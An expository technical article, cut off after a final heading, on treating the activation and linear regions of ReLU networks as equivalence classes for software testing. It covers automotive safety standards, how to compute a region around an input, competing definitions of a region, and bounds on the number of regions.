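# Linear regions of ReLU networks as input classes for testing

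## Equivalence classes in software testing and the piecewise-linear network

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network whose hidden units, or neurons, pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The network divides its input space into regions with flat sides, and inside each region it computes a single affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. With one input and one output, its graph is a chain of straight pieces, which is why people also call it a piecewise-linear network.

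Software testers have long split up input spaces because nobody can run a program on every input. They group the inputs that the program should treat alike and try one from each group. The linear regions of a ReLU network seem to provide such groups already. Whether they can serve as test classes depends on what a tester needs from a class, which is easiest to see in an ordinary program.

### Classes and borders in an ordinary program

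Suppose a program prices parcels by weight. A parcel of up to 2 kg costs 5 euros. Each kilogram between 2 and 10 adds 2 euros, and each kilogram above 10 adds 5. The program must reject weights of zero or less and weights above 30 kg.

```
if w <= 0 or w > 30:  reject
elif w <= 2:          price = 5
elif w <= 10:         price = 5 + 2*(w - 2)
else:                 price = 21 + 5*(w - 10)
```

An equivalence class is a set of inputs that the software should treat alike, so one test can represent the whole set. The tariff yields five such classes. Two contain the invalid weights, and the other three contain the valid weights up to 2 kg, from 2 to 10 kg, and from 10 to 30 kg. Testing −1, 1, 6, 20 and 40 kg covers all five. The tester also needs an oracle, a source of the correct output for each input. Here the oracle is the tariff, which gives 5, 13 and 71 for 1, 6 and 20 kg and rejects −1 and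 40 kg.

Suppose the programmer typed 3 instead of 2 in the second line. All five tests still pass, because 1 kg is below both numbers and 6 kg is above both. A parcel of 2.1 kg exposes the mistake, since it should cost 5.20 euros and the program charges 5. Testers therefore add boundary values, which are inputs on or just beside the border between two classes. *Verification methods and derivation techniques*, guidance from the open-source vehicle software project Eclipse S-CORE, recommends testing the next representable value above a range's minimum, the one below its maximum, and a value from the middle for comparison.

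When a program has several inputs, combining their classes multiplies the number of tests. Briand (2011), in lecture slides on testing, splits the day, month and year of a date into 3, 4 and 3 classes, which gives 36 combinations to test, and notes that this may be too many. Briand also states that the technique assumes the program behaves similarly across a class. The tester doesn't know whether this is true. It is false in the parcel program with the typing error, where some weights in the class from 2 to 10 kg get the right price and others get the wrong one.

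### What the vehicle standards require

Part 6 of ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, covers software and includes these techniques. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reproduces the rule from the 2011 edition, which requires developers to derive the test cases for a software unit by four methods: analysis of requirements, generation and analysis of equivalence classes, analysis of boundary values, and error guessing, which draws on experience of what tends to break. In general, the strength of the standard's recommendation for a method depends on the function's risk grade, from A (lowest) to D (highest).

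The current edition of Part 6, published in 2018, keeps the same four methods. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends them to machine learning. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a form it uses for material not yet ready for a full standard. According to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), developers must derive the test cases for an AI component by best practice, including a suitable combination of the four methods from ISO 26262-6:2018. Every test case must also have pass/fail criteria, so developers need a test oracle.

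Equivalence classes are part of the current rules for machine-learned components in cars, but the rules leave open how to find the classes of a trained network. ISO explains in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that the range of applications and the pace of change rule out detailed requirements on process or product, and its scope statement excludes the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) likewise describes the document as strictly non-prescriptive about implementation mechanisms.

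It helps to know which component a test addresses. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) divides an AI-based estimator of battery charge between two standards. The trained model and the AI system around it fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while a conventional pre-processing step inside that system stays under ISO 26262. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) assigns equivalence classes and boundary values to the pre- and post-processing algorithms, and also applies them to the training data. One of its requirements is for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. The seven test cases for this requirement include a set of 9,000 images and a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated, both of which fail. Another requirement allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden, with tests at 69.9%, 70.0% and 70.1%. These are sound uses of the technique because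 the requirements set numerical limits. The technique is less easily applied to the network itself.

The usual problem is that there is no complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and find only fragments, such as a height below 8 feet. They then estimate what share of the testing methods in ISO 26262 would remain applicable in two cases, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. About 52% remain applicable without a specification if people can interpret the implementation, compared with 97% when there is a specification but the implementation is opaque. These figures rest on the two researchers' own judgement of each method, but the gap is wide. It matters for ReLU regions because they are derived from the implementation and don't provide a specification.

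Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) were harsher in the slightly later *Safely Entering the Deep*. After workshops with Swedish automotive experts, they concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). But their examples, source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing, both start from code. The standard's equivalence classes start from requirements, so the objection applies to them only where the requirement is missing.

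The wording of the standards is also being revised. ISO moved ISO/PAS 8800 to the stage "to be revised" on February 10, 2026, and ISO's list of new work items (2026) includes a proposed Part 1 on definitions and concepts. Work on a new Part 6 of ISO 26262 began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The vocabulary for the same revision, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, was still a working draft in March 2026. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gave 2027 as the earliest release date and listed tailoring Part 6 to machine learning among the planned changes.

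Outside the car industry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Testing of AI. Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) applies the general software-testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. A draft standard on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029-3, proposes statistical methods to complement formal ones, partly because the inputs have so many dimensions.

### The network as a branching program

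The parcel tariff happens to be a ReLU network already. For valid weights, the three price formulas collapse into one line:

$$\text{price}(w) = 5 + 2\max(0,\, w-2) + 3\max(0,\, w-10)$$

Each max(0, ·) is a ReLU neuron. The first switches on above 2 kg and the second above 10 kg, where it adds 3 euros per kilogram to the 2 that the first is already adding. A list that records, for one input, which neurons are on and which are off is the activation pattern of that input. The tariff network has three:

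| Valid weight | First neuron | Second neuron | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 kg | off | off | 5 |
| above 2, up to 10 kg | on | off | 2w + 1 |
| above 10 kg | on | on | 5w − 29 |

The fourth combination, first off and second on, never occurs, since no parcel weighs more than 10 kg and at most 2.

A general network takes a vector x of d numbers and sends it through several layers. Layer ℓ multiplies the output of the layer before it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies the ReLU to every entry:

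$$a^{(\ell)} = \max\!\big(0,\; W^{(\ell)} a^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad a^{(0)} = x$$

The last layer leaves out the ReLU and returns Wa + b. The activation pattern s(x) is a string of N zeros and ones, one for each hidden neuron. A neuron's entry is 1 if the input to its ReLU is positive and 0 otherwise.

Two inputs x and x′ are equivalent if they have the same activation pattern, s(x) = s(x′). This is an equivalence relation because equality of strings is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so every input belongs to exactly one class. A class is called an activation region, or simply a region, if it has full dimension and isn't just a thin slice along a border.

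The argument so far would work for any labelling of inputs whatever, including by the last digit of their file size. What makes the activation pattern interesting is the function inside the class. Fix a pattern and replace each ReLU by what it does there: multiply by 1 if the neuron is on, by 0 if it is off. Collect these ones and zeros for layer ℓ on the diagonal of a matrix D⁽ℓ⁾. For every input with this pattern,

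$$a^{(\ell)} = D^{(\ell)}\big(W^{(\ell)} a^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\big)$$

and the max has gone. The first layer is now affine in x. The second is an affine function of the first, hence also affine in x, and so on to the output, which has the form Ax + c with one matrix A and one vector c for the whole region. With two hidden layers, for instance, A = W⁽³⁾D⁽²⁾W⁽²⁾D⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾. Another pattern puts other ones and zeros into the product and in general gives another A.

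A similar picture appeared in program testing decades earlier. A path through a program is one sequence of outcomes at its branches, and the inputs that follow a path form its input domain. When the branch conditions are linear inequalities in the inputs, these domains have flat boundaries. *A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing* (1980), by Lee White and Edward Cohen, builds a testing method on this and distinguishes two kinds of fault. In a computation error, the input follows the right path but the program applies the wrong formula. In a domain error, a boundary is in the wrong place, so some inputs take the wrong path.

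Their strategy is to look for domain errors with tests at the borders. For a program with two inputs, a border is a line segment. The tester puts two test points on it, near its ends, and a third a small distance ε off it, between the other two. If the correct border is more than ε away from this one, at least one of the three points lands in the wrong domain, and its output reveals the fault. With d inputs, the method needs d points on each border and one off it, so the number of tests per domain grows only linearly with the number of inputs and the number of conditions along the path. For the one-input parcel program, the method reduces to testing the boundary values 2.0 and 2.1.

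A ReLU neuron is a branch of this kind: if z > 0, output z, else output 0. A network with N hidden neurons is therefore a program with N such branches and no loops, and it has up to 2^N paths, one for each activation pattern. Ten neurons allow 1,024 paths, twenty allow about a million, and a hundred allow more than 10³⁰. Many of these combinations may be impossible, like the fourth one in the tariff.

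The parallel is weaker at the borders. White and Cohen assumed that neighbouring domains compute different functions and that an input on the wrong path doesn't produce the right output by coincidence. A ReLU network is continuous, so the formulas of two neighbouring regions agree exactly on their shared border, and a test there can't distinguish them. At a distance ε from the border, they differ only by an amount proportional to ε. There is also no obvious correct place for a neuron to switch. The 2 kg limit is written in the tariff, but a network's borders result from training, and written requirements seldom mention them.

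### Two requirements for a usable partition

A tester who runs one test per class and wants to draw conclusions about the untested inputs needs two things from the partition.

The number of classes has to be small enough for tests to cover them all. Briand's program with three inputs had 36 combinations, enough to draw comment, and each additional neuron in a network can double the count. Whether tests can cover a network's classes in practice depends on how many activation patterns actually occur, and how many of those occur on inputs the system will receive.

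The output must also be right for every member of a class or wrong for every member. Sharing an affine function does not guarantee this. Suppose training had set the first neuron of the parcel network to switch at 3 kg instead of 2 kg. With both neurons off, the network would output 5 euros for everything up to 3 kg, which is right up to 2 kg and wrong after that. A test at 1 kg would pass even though the output is wrong for a third of the region. From 3 to 10 kg, the network would output 2w − 1 euros, which is always 2 euros too little, so any single test there would reveal the fault.

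A single passing test can mislead even when the region's borders are exactly right. If a network computed 3w − 5 between 2 and 10 kg, a test at 6 kg would return the correct 13 euros, but every other weight in the region would get the wrong price. An affine function of d inputs with one output has d + 1 free coefficients, so it takes d + 1 well-spread tests to determine it. If the correct answer is also affine on the region, passing those tests shows that the network is correct throughout the region, a guarantee that ordinary equivalence classes don't provide. Parcels need only two tests per region. Greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels would need 785, and nobody has an affine formula for the correct answer.

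Some requirements define correctness only over a set of inputs. In the worked example by Hawkins, a stop-sign detector must find the sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. A detector that misses one frame in twenty complies, whichever frames those are. A tester could still ask whether the hits and misses are grouped by linear region, but the requirement gives no reason to expect it.

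The two requirements conflict. A partition that puts every input in its own class is perfectly uniform but impossible to cover, while a single class for all inputs needs only one test but supports no conclusion. Activation regions fall between these extremes, and the network's weights, rather than the tester, determine how finely they divide the inputs.

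## Computing the region around a given input

A trained network doesn't list its regions explicitly, but a tester can compute the region around a given input in a few standard steps. The tester runs the input forward, records which neurons are on, multiplies the layers together to get the affine function, writes one inequality per neuron, and removes the redundant inequalities. The remaining inequalities define the region's flat sides, called facets, and each facet separates the region from a neighbouring one.

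### Seven regions from three neurons

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad f = h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$$

At the input (0.8, 0.6) the neurons receive 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. All three are positive, so the activation pattern is 111 and the output is 0.8 + 0.6 − 2 · 0.4 = 0.6. With all three neurons on, the affine function is f = x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2 − x₁ − x₂. At (0.8, 0.6) this function also equals 0.6.

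In a larger network, software can find the affine function Ax + c without computing the matrix product from the previous section. Inside a region, the rows of A are the gradients of the outputs with respect to the input, which any deep-learning library can compute, and c is the output at x minus Ax.

Each neuron switches along a line: x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 or x₁ + x₂ = 1. These lines cut the plane into seven regions:

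| Pattern | Where | f |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | 0 |
| 100 | x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₁ |
| 010 | x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₂ |
| 110 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | x₁ + x₂ |
| 101 | x₂ < 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ |
| 011 | x₁ < 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − 2x₁ − x₂ |
| 111 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ |

Three neurons allow eight patterns. The missing one is 001, which would need two negative numbers with a sum above 1.

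### One inequality per neuron

In the first layer, the inequalities follow directly from the weights. A neuron in a later layer receives the outputs of other neurons, so the tester first has to express what it receives in terms of x. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, give formulas that do this layer by layer. They write the pattern of layer j as a vector s⁽ʲ⁾ with +1 for each neuron that is on and −1 for each that is off:

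$$\Phi^{(j)} = \operatorname{diag}\big(s^{(j)}\big)\, W^{(j)}\, \operatorname{diag}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(s^{(j-1)})\big)\, \Phi^{(j-1)}$$

$$\beta^{(j)} = \operatorname{diag}\big(s^{(j)}\big)\Big( W^{(j)}\, \operatorname{diag}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(s^{(j-1)})\big)\, \beta^{(j-1)} + b^{(j)} \Big)$$

The recursion starts at the input, where Φ⁽⁰⁾ is the identity matrix, β⁽⁰⁾ is zero and s⁽⁰⁾ consists of ones. Applying ReLU to the signs turns +1 into 1 and −1 into 0, which deletes the neurons of the previous layer that are off. The weights W and biases b then act as usual. The leftmost factor reverses the sign of a row if its neuron is off, so that all the inequalities point the same way. Stacking the rows of all layers gives the whole region:

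$$\Phi x + \beta \ge 0$$

Gaines and Bi print this last line with ≤, but it must be ≥ under their convention that +1 means on. For the output layer, the same formulas without the leftmost factor give A and c.

To see a second layer at work, add a neuron y = max(0, f − 0.4) to the example and make it the network's output. At (0.8, 0.6) it receives 0.2, so it is on and the pattern becomes 1111. The first layer contributes the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) with constants 0, 0 and −1. The weights of y are (1, 1, −2) and its bias is −0.4. Multiplying out gives the row (−1, −1) and the constant 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. The region is therefore

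$$x_1 \ge 0, \qquad x_2 \ge 0, \qquad x_1 + x_2 - 1 \ge 0, \qquad 1.6 - x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$$

This region is a trapezoid with corners (1, 0), (1.6, 0), (0, 1.6) and (0, 1), and everywhere in it y = 1.6 − x₁ − x₂.

The tester can also use the inequalities to find how far the result extends around the input. Dividing each left-hand side by the length of its row of coefficients gives the distance to that neuron's border, here 0.8, 0.6, 0.28 and 0.14. Every input closer than 0.14 to (0.8, 0.6) has the same pattern and formula.

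### Facets and neighbours

Some inequalities only repeat what the others already guarantee. To find out whether neuron i contributes a facet, Gaines and Bi loosen its inequality by 1 and keep the rest. They then solve a linear program, which optimises a linear expression under linear inequalities:

$$\text{minimise } \Phi_i x + \beta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi_i x + \beta_i \ge -1, \quad \Phi_k x + \beta_k \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } k \ne i$$

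If the minimum is below zero, the original inequality excludes some inputs, and neuron i forms a facet. Otherwise the inequality is redundant. In the trapezoid, x₁ can fall to −1, for instance at (−1, 2), once h₁'s inequality no longer prevents it, so h₁ forms a facet. By the same test, the other three neurons also form facets. Crossing a facet switches one neuron, so the four neighbours have the patterns 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110.

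Around (−0.5, −0.5), all four neurons are off, and the inequalities are −x₁ ≥ 0, −x₂ ≥ 0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and 0.4 ≥ 0. The last one doesn't contain x, because every neuron that feeds y is off, so y doesn't form a facet. When neither input is positive, the smallest value of 1 − x₁ − x₂ is 1, so h₃ doesn't form a facet either. Switching h₃ on from here would produce the missing pattern 001, and the linear program shows that no such region exists. The region has two facets and two neighbours.

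Computing one region thus requires solving one linear program per hidden neuron, each with d variables. Repeating this step from neighbour to neighbour gives a search over all regions, which have at most 2d facets on average.

If two neurons switch in exactly the same place, the test wrongly marks both of their inequalities as redundant, because loosening either one changes nothing while the other still holds. Gaines and Bi assume this does not happen. It almost never happens with random weights, but it does in a network with duplicated neurons.

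### Why borders bend

The border of y is the set of inputs where f = 0.4. From below, it runs up the vertical line x₁ = 0.4. At (0.4, 0) the neuron h₂ switches on, the formula for f changes from x₁ to x₁ + x₂, and the border turns to follow x₁ + x₂ = 0.4. At (0, 0.4) h₁ switches off, and the border continues left along x₂ = 0.4.

A separate second piece lies farther out, because f falls again beyond the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. It runs from the lower right along x₁ + 2x₂ = 1.6 to (1.6, 0), then along x₁ + x₂ = 1.6 to (0, 1.6), and then towards the upper left along 2x₁ + x₂ = 1.6.

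The two pieces together cut six of the seven regions in two but do not cross region 000, where f is 0 throughout. The network with y therefore has 6 · 2 + 1 = 13 activation regions. Gaines and Bi draw a network with the same counts in which the border of the fourth neuron is a closed ring.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) states the general rule. With more than two inputs, the lines become hyperplanes. A neuron in the first hidden layer switches along one hyperplane. A later neuron's border follows one hyperplane inside each region of the preceding layers and can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's border.

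In a classifier, the border between two answers bends in the same way. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) shows a convolutional network that distinguishes Egyptian cats from Tabby cats in photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. Its decision boundary is a single hyperplane of the final layer, which the four earlier layers fold many times. In the small example, if y > 0 meant "accept", the border of y would be the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. Only the network's slope changes at the other borders.

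### Convexity and the six definitions of a region

Each activation region is an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex. If two inputs share an activation pattern, so does every input on the line segment between them. A tester can therefore cover the whole segment by checking its two ends.

Linear regions don't have this property. A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function, and it may join several activation regions. In the example, y is off in seven of the thirteen activation regions. Four lie side by side at the lower left and three at the upper right, so they form two linear regions on which the output is 0. In the other six activation regions, y is on and has a different formula in each. This makes eight linear regions in total, all of which happen to be convex.

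If the network outputs v = max(0, 0.4 − f) instead of y, the output switches at the same border but in the opposite direction, so it is 0 on the band between the two pieces of the border. This band is a single linear region, but it isn't convex. It contains the inputs (0.6, −1) and (−1, 0.6) but not their midpoint (−0.2, −0.2), where v is 0.4.

Researchers have used the word "region" for several of these things. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, collect six definitions from the literature. The last two columns apply them to the example, once with y as the output and once with v:

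| Definition | What counts as one region | y | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Activation region | all inputs with one pattern, even if they fill only a line or a point | 13 | 13 |
| 2. Proper activation region | the same, but only if it has full dimension | 13 | 13 |
| 3. Convex region | one piece of the smallest division into convex polyhedra that meet face to face, with one affine function on each | 8 | 10 |
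| 4. Open connected region | a largest connected open set with one affine function | 8 | 8 |
| 5. Closed connected region | a largest connected closed set of full dimension with one affine function | 8 | 8 |
| 6. Affine region | all inputs with one affine function, connected or not | 7 | 8 |

The count never rises from one definition to the next. With y, the two separate areas of zero output form one affine region, so the count is 7 rather than 8. With v, covering the non-convex band takes three convex pieces, so the count is 10 rather than 8.

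Stargalla and colleagues give examples where successive definitions that agree on these two networks produce different counts. In one example, one neuron receives an input and another receives its negative, so both are off only where that input is zero. Two of the seven activation patterns therefore cover at most a half-line each, which leaves five proper activation regions. Definitions 4 and 5 differ because a closed region can extend along a thin slice through its neighbour and connect to another piece. One of their example functions has 9 open connected regions, 8 closed connected regions and 7 affine regions. Counting the regions exactly is computationally hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer.

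The choice of definition matters to a tester because Definitions 1 and 2 depend on how the network is built, while the other four depend only on the function it computes. Adding a neuron whose output is unused splits activation regions without changing any of the network's outputs. Affine regions, however, can group inputs that need separate tests. For example, the output y is 0 at the lower left because h₁ and h₂ are small, and 0 at the upper right because h₃ lowers f. A wrong weight on h₃ could cause errors at the upper right but not at the lower left, so a test at (−1, −1) would not detect them.

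How often activation regions merge depends on the network. Hanin and Rolnick name two causes: a whole layer is off, or two neighbouring regions happen to have the same formula. In the example, a whole layer is often off because the second layer has only one neuron. They show that, in general, most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the two counts are usually close. Comparing published numbers can still be misleading because papers define the terms differently. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) defines a "linear region" by its set of active neurons, which makes it an activation region.

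### Rounding near a facet

All of this assumes exact arithmetic. The input (0.8, 0.2) lies on the border of h₃, where x₁ + x₂ − 1 = 0. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.8 and 0.2 and then subtracting 1 gives 0, so h₃ is off. Subtracting 1 from 0.8 and then adding 0.2 gives about 5.6 · 10⁻¹⁷, so h₃ is on. Different processors and libraries add in different orders, so the same network can assign the same input to different regions on two machines.

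Because the network is continuous, the two values of f differ by only about 10⁻¹⁶. The affine function, however, changes from x₁ + x₂ to 2 − x₁ − x₂, which reverses the gradient. A tester who stores patterns as class labels should therefore also store the distance to the nearest border and treat labels at very small distances as uncertain.

Rounding also affects the search for facets, because solvers work with tolerances and can miss a very thin region. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) describe their tool *SplineCam*, which draws the regions on a two-dimensional slice of the input space, as exact "up to machine precision". Gaines and Bi loosen the inequality under test partly to reduce such errors. Even so, they report an average of 6,884.87 regions for trained networks with five inputs and one hidden layer of 16 neurons, while every such network without coincidences has exactly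 6,885. With three inputs they report 696.80 instead of 697. They don't explain the shortfall, but occasionally missing a region because of rounding would produce it.

A zero bias can cause problems even in exact arithmetic. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, point out that if all the neurons feeding a ReLU are off, it receives only its own bias. If y had no bias, it would receive exactly 0 throughout region 000, and its "border" would fill the region. Counting zero as off, as the activation pattern does, resolves the ambiguity because y is then off throughout the region.

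### Which networks have exact regions

The method works for any network whose parts are affine or piecewise affine. A convolution is an affine map that reuses the same few weights across the image, and a skip connection adds an earlier layer's output to a later one. Huchette and colleagues treat both as special cases of the fully connected network. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, so this constant replaces the zeros in the matrices D. Hard tanh is flat below −1 and above 1 and rises in between, so each neuron has three states instead of two. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the activation regions are convex for every piecewise-linear activation.

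Max pooling outputs the largest of several values. As long as the same entry is largest, it copies that entry. The pattern therefore has to record which entry is largest, and a pool of four values adds three inequalities, one for each value the largest must exceed.

Batch normalisation rescales what a neuron receives, z, by a mean μ and a variance v:

$$\hat z = \gamma\, \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

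Here γ and β are trained numbers and ε is a small constant. In inference mode μ and v are stored constants too, so the step is affine and the tester can absorb it into the weights and biases. During training the network computes μ and v from the current batch, as Qi and colleagues stress, so the region around one image depends on the other images in the batch. The tester therefore has to switch the network to inference mode before computing regions.

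Layer normalisation looks similar but isn't affine, even in a trained network. It normalises each sample by that sample's own features (*An Efficient FPGA-Based Accelerator for Swin Transformer*, 2023), so the network divides by a quantity that varies with x.

Networks with smooth activations have no exact linear regions. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It returns 0.84 at z = 1 and −0.16 at z = −1, where ReLU returns 1 and 0. SiLU, a form of the Swish activation, is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Neither GELU nor SiLU has a straight piece in its graph. A tester could still record which neurons receive positive numbers, but inputs with the same pattern would no longer share an affine function. Balestriero and colleagues note that their theory extends to Swish and similar functions only from a probabilistic viewpoint.

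*Three Decades of Activations* (2024) gives the formula for SwiGLU, a gated unit that computes two linear maps of its input, applies Swish to one of them and multiplies the results. Even with ReLU in place of Swish, the product would be quadratic rather than linear wherever the ReLU is on.

Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. At the end of a classifier, it doesn't change which class ranks first, so the tester can stop just before it. In a transformer, softmax is inside the attention layers, which multiply two linear maps of their input together, apply softmax to the products and multiply the result by a third linear map. None of these three steps is piecewise affine in the input.

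How much of current practice the method covers depends on the type of network. *What comes after transformers?* (2024) describes ReLU as still widely used, while transformers introduced other activations. In April 2025, Huchette and colleagues still called ReLU the most common activation, but they cited works from 2015 and 2018 as support. According to *A Flexible Template for Edge Generative AI with High-Accuracy Accelerated Softmax* (2024), the original transformer used ReLU between its attention layers, while the image network ViT and the language model GPT-2 replaced it with GELU. The Swin vision transformer also uses GELU, and Meta's Llama language models, first released in 2023, use SwiGLU.

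Convolutional perception networks with ReLU have exact linear regions, while vision transformers and language models don't. In a transformer that kept ReLU, a tester could still compute the linear regions of one feed-forward block in the space of that block's inputs. The resulting classes would be sets of internal vectors, and many different images or texts could produce vectors in the same class.

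## Estimating the number of regions from the architecture

The size of a network limits how many regions it can have, so a tester can estimate the number before computing any of them. The simplest limit is 2^N, the number of possible activation patterns in a network with N ReLUs. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) note in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that a ReLU network cannot have more linear regions than activation patterns.

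This upper bound is usually much higher than the actual number of regions. The parcel network has three of its four possible patterns and the three-neuron example has seven of its eight, but the share shrinks quickly as the number of neurons grows beyond the number of inputs.

### An exact formula for one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a hyperplane, and these hyperplanes cut the input space into regions. With two inputs, the hyperplanes are lines. If m lines already cross the plane and a new line meets each of them at a different point, the crossings divide the new line into m + 1 pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so the new line adds m + 1 regions, and the total goes from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) uses this argument to count the regions of a one-layer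 network.

With d inputs, the new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions. The m older hyperplanes cut it into pieces, and each piece splits one region. If R(m, d) is the number of regions,

$$R(m+1, d) = R(m, d) + R(m, d-1)$$

The solution is

$$R(N, d) = \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{N}{j}$$

where the binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of N. Thomas Zaslavsky proved in 1975 that N hyperplanes never produce more regions than this, and that they produce exactly this many if and only if they are in general position. In the plane, that means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet in one point. Hyperplanes with random weights are in general position with probability 1.

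The formula explains why every such network with 16 neurons and 5 inputs has exactly 6,885 regions:

$$1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1820 + 4368 = 6885$$

This is about a tenth of the 65,536 possible patterns. Training moves the regions of a one-layer network but can't change their number unless it creates a coincidence between the hyperplanes.

If the number of inputs d is at least the number of neurons N, the formula includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^N. If there are many more neurons than inputs, the last term dominates and the sum is close to N^d/d!. With 5 inputs, this approximation gives 8,738 for 16 neurons, which is 27% too high, but it is less than 2% too high for 300 neurons.

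### How depth multiplies regions

A deep network can have many more regions than a one-layer network of the same size, because a layer can fold the input space. Take one input between 0 and 1 and combine two neurons into

$$t(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

The function t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so x and 1 − x give the same value. Feeding t(x) into a second layer with the same weights folds the interval again, so t(t(x)) has four straight pieces, and each further layer doubles that number. Ten layers of two neurons therefore produce 1,024 pieces, while a single layer with the same total of 20 neurons divides the whole line into at most 21.

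Montúfar and colleagues fold each input coordinate separately. They split a layer of n neurons into d groups, and each group folds its own coordinate about n/d times. The layer thereby lays about (n/d)^d boxes on top of one another, and whatever the later layers do to one box happens in all of them. If L hidden layers have widths n₁ to n_L, all at least d, then some choice of weights produces at least

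$$\left( \prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \left\lfloor \frac{n_\ell}{d} \right\rfloor^{d} \right) \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n_L}{j}$$

regions, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, raise this lower bound by adding 1 to each rounded number, provided that every layer has at least 3d neurons. For one input they also find the exact maximum. It is the product of all the terms n_ℓ + 1, as long as every layer has at least three neurons. Five layers of four neurons can reach 5⁵ = 3,125 regions.

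For an upper bound, the tester can apply the one-layer formula inside each region of the preceding layers and multiply the results. Montúfar published a bound of this kind in 2017. Serra and colleagues tighten it by tracking dimensions. In a region where only k neurons of a layer are on, the layer's output can vary in at most k directions, so the later layers can't make cuts in any others. Their bound is

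$$\sum_{(j_1,\dots,j_L)} \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \binom{n_\ell}{j_\ell}, \qquad 0 \le j_\ell \le \min\{d,\; n_1 - j_1,\; \dots,\; n_{\ell-1} - j_{\ell-1},\; n_\ell\}$$

The effect is largest when the inputs outnumber the neurons. For example, a network with 784 inputs and 22 neurons in two layers has a bound of 4,194,303 regions, one less than 2²², if 21 neurons are in the first layer and one is in the second. The bound falls to 2,449,868 with 11 neurons in each layer, and to 23 with one neuron in the first layer and 21 in the second. In the last case, the first neuron reduces the input to a single number, so all later borders are parallel.

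A single layer of 22 neurons can produce all 2^22 = 4,194,304 regions if it has at least 22 inputs. Serra and colleagues prove more generally that when a network has at least as many inputs as neurons, dividing the neurons into several equally wide layers lowers the maximum number of regions. Depth can therefore raise the maximum only when there are fewer inputs than neurons.

In that case, however, the 2018 upper bound is often no tighter than the 2017 one. For example, with 5 inputs and three layers of 100 neurons, at least 95 neurons remain after each subtraction, so the extra conditions never apply and the two bounds are equal.

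Later work refines this counting method. *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018) keeps a histogram of how many regions have outputs of each dimension. It propagates the worst possible histogram through the network, using one matrix per layer, and the entries of the last histogram add up to the bound. *Using activation histograms to bound the number of affine regions* (2021) derives tighter bounds from better histograms. The exact maximum for deep networks with several inputs is still unknown. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) studies another piecewise-linear architecture, and as of November 2026 its overview of earlier work mentioned an exact result for deep ReLU networks only for one input.

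### What to expect from typical weights

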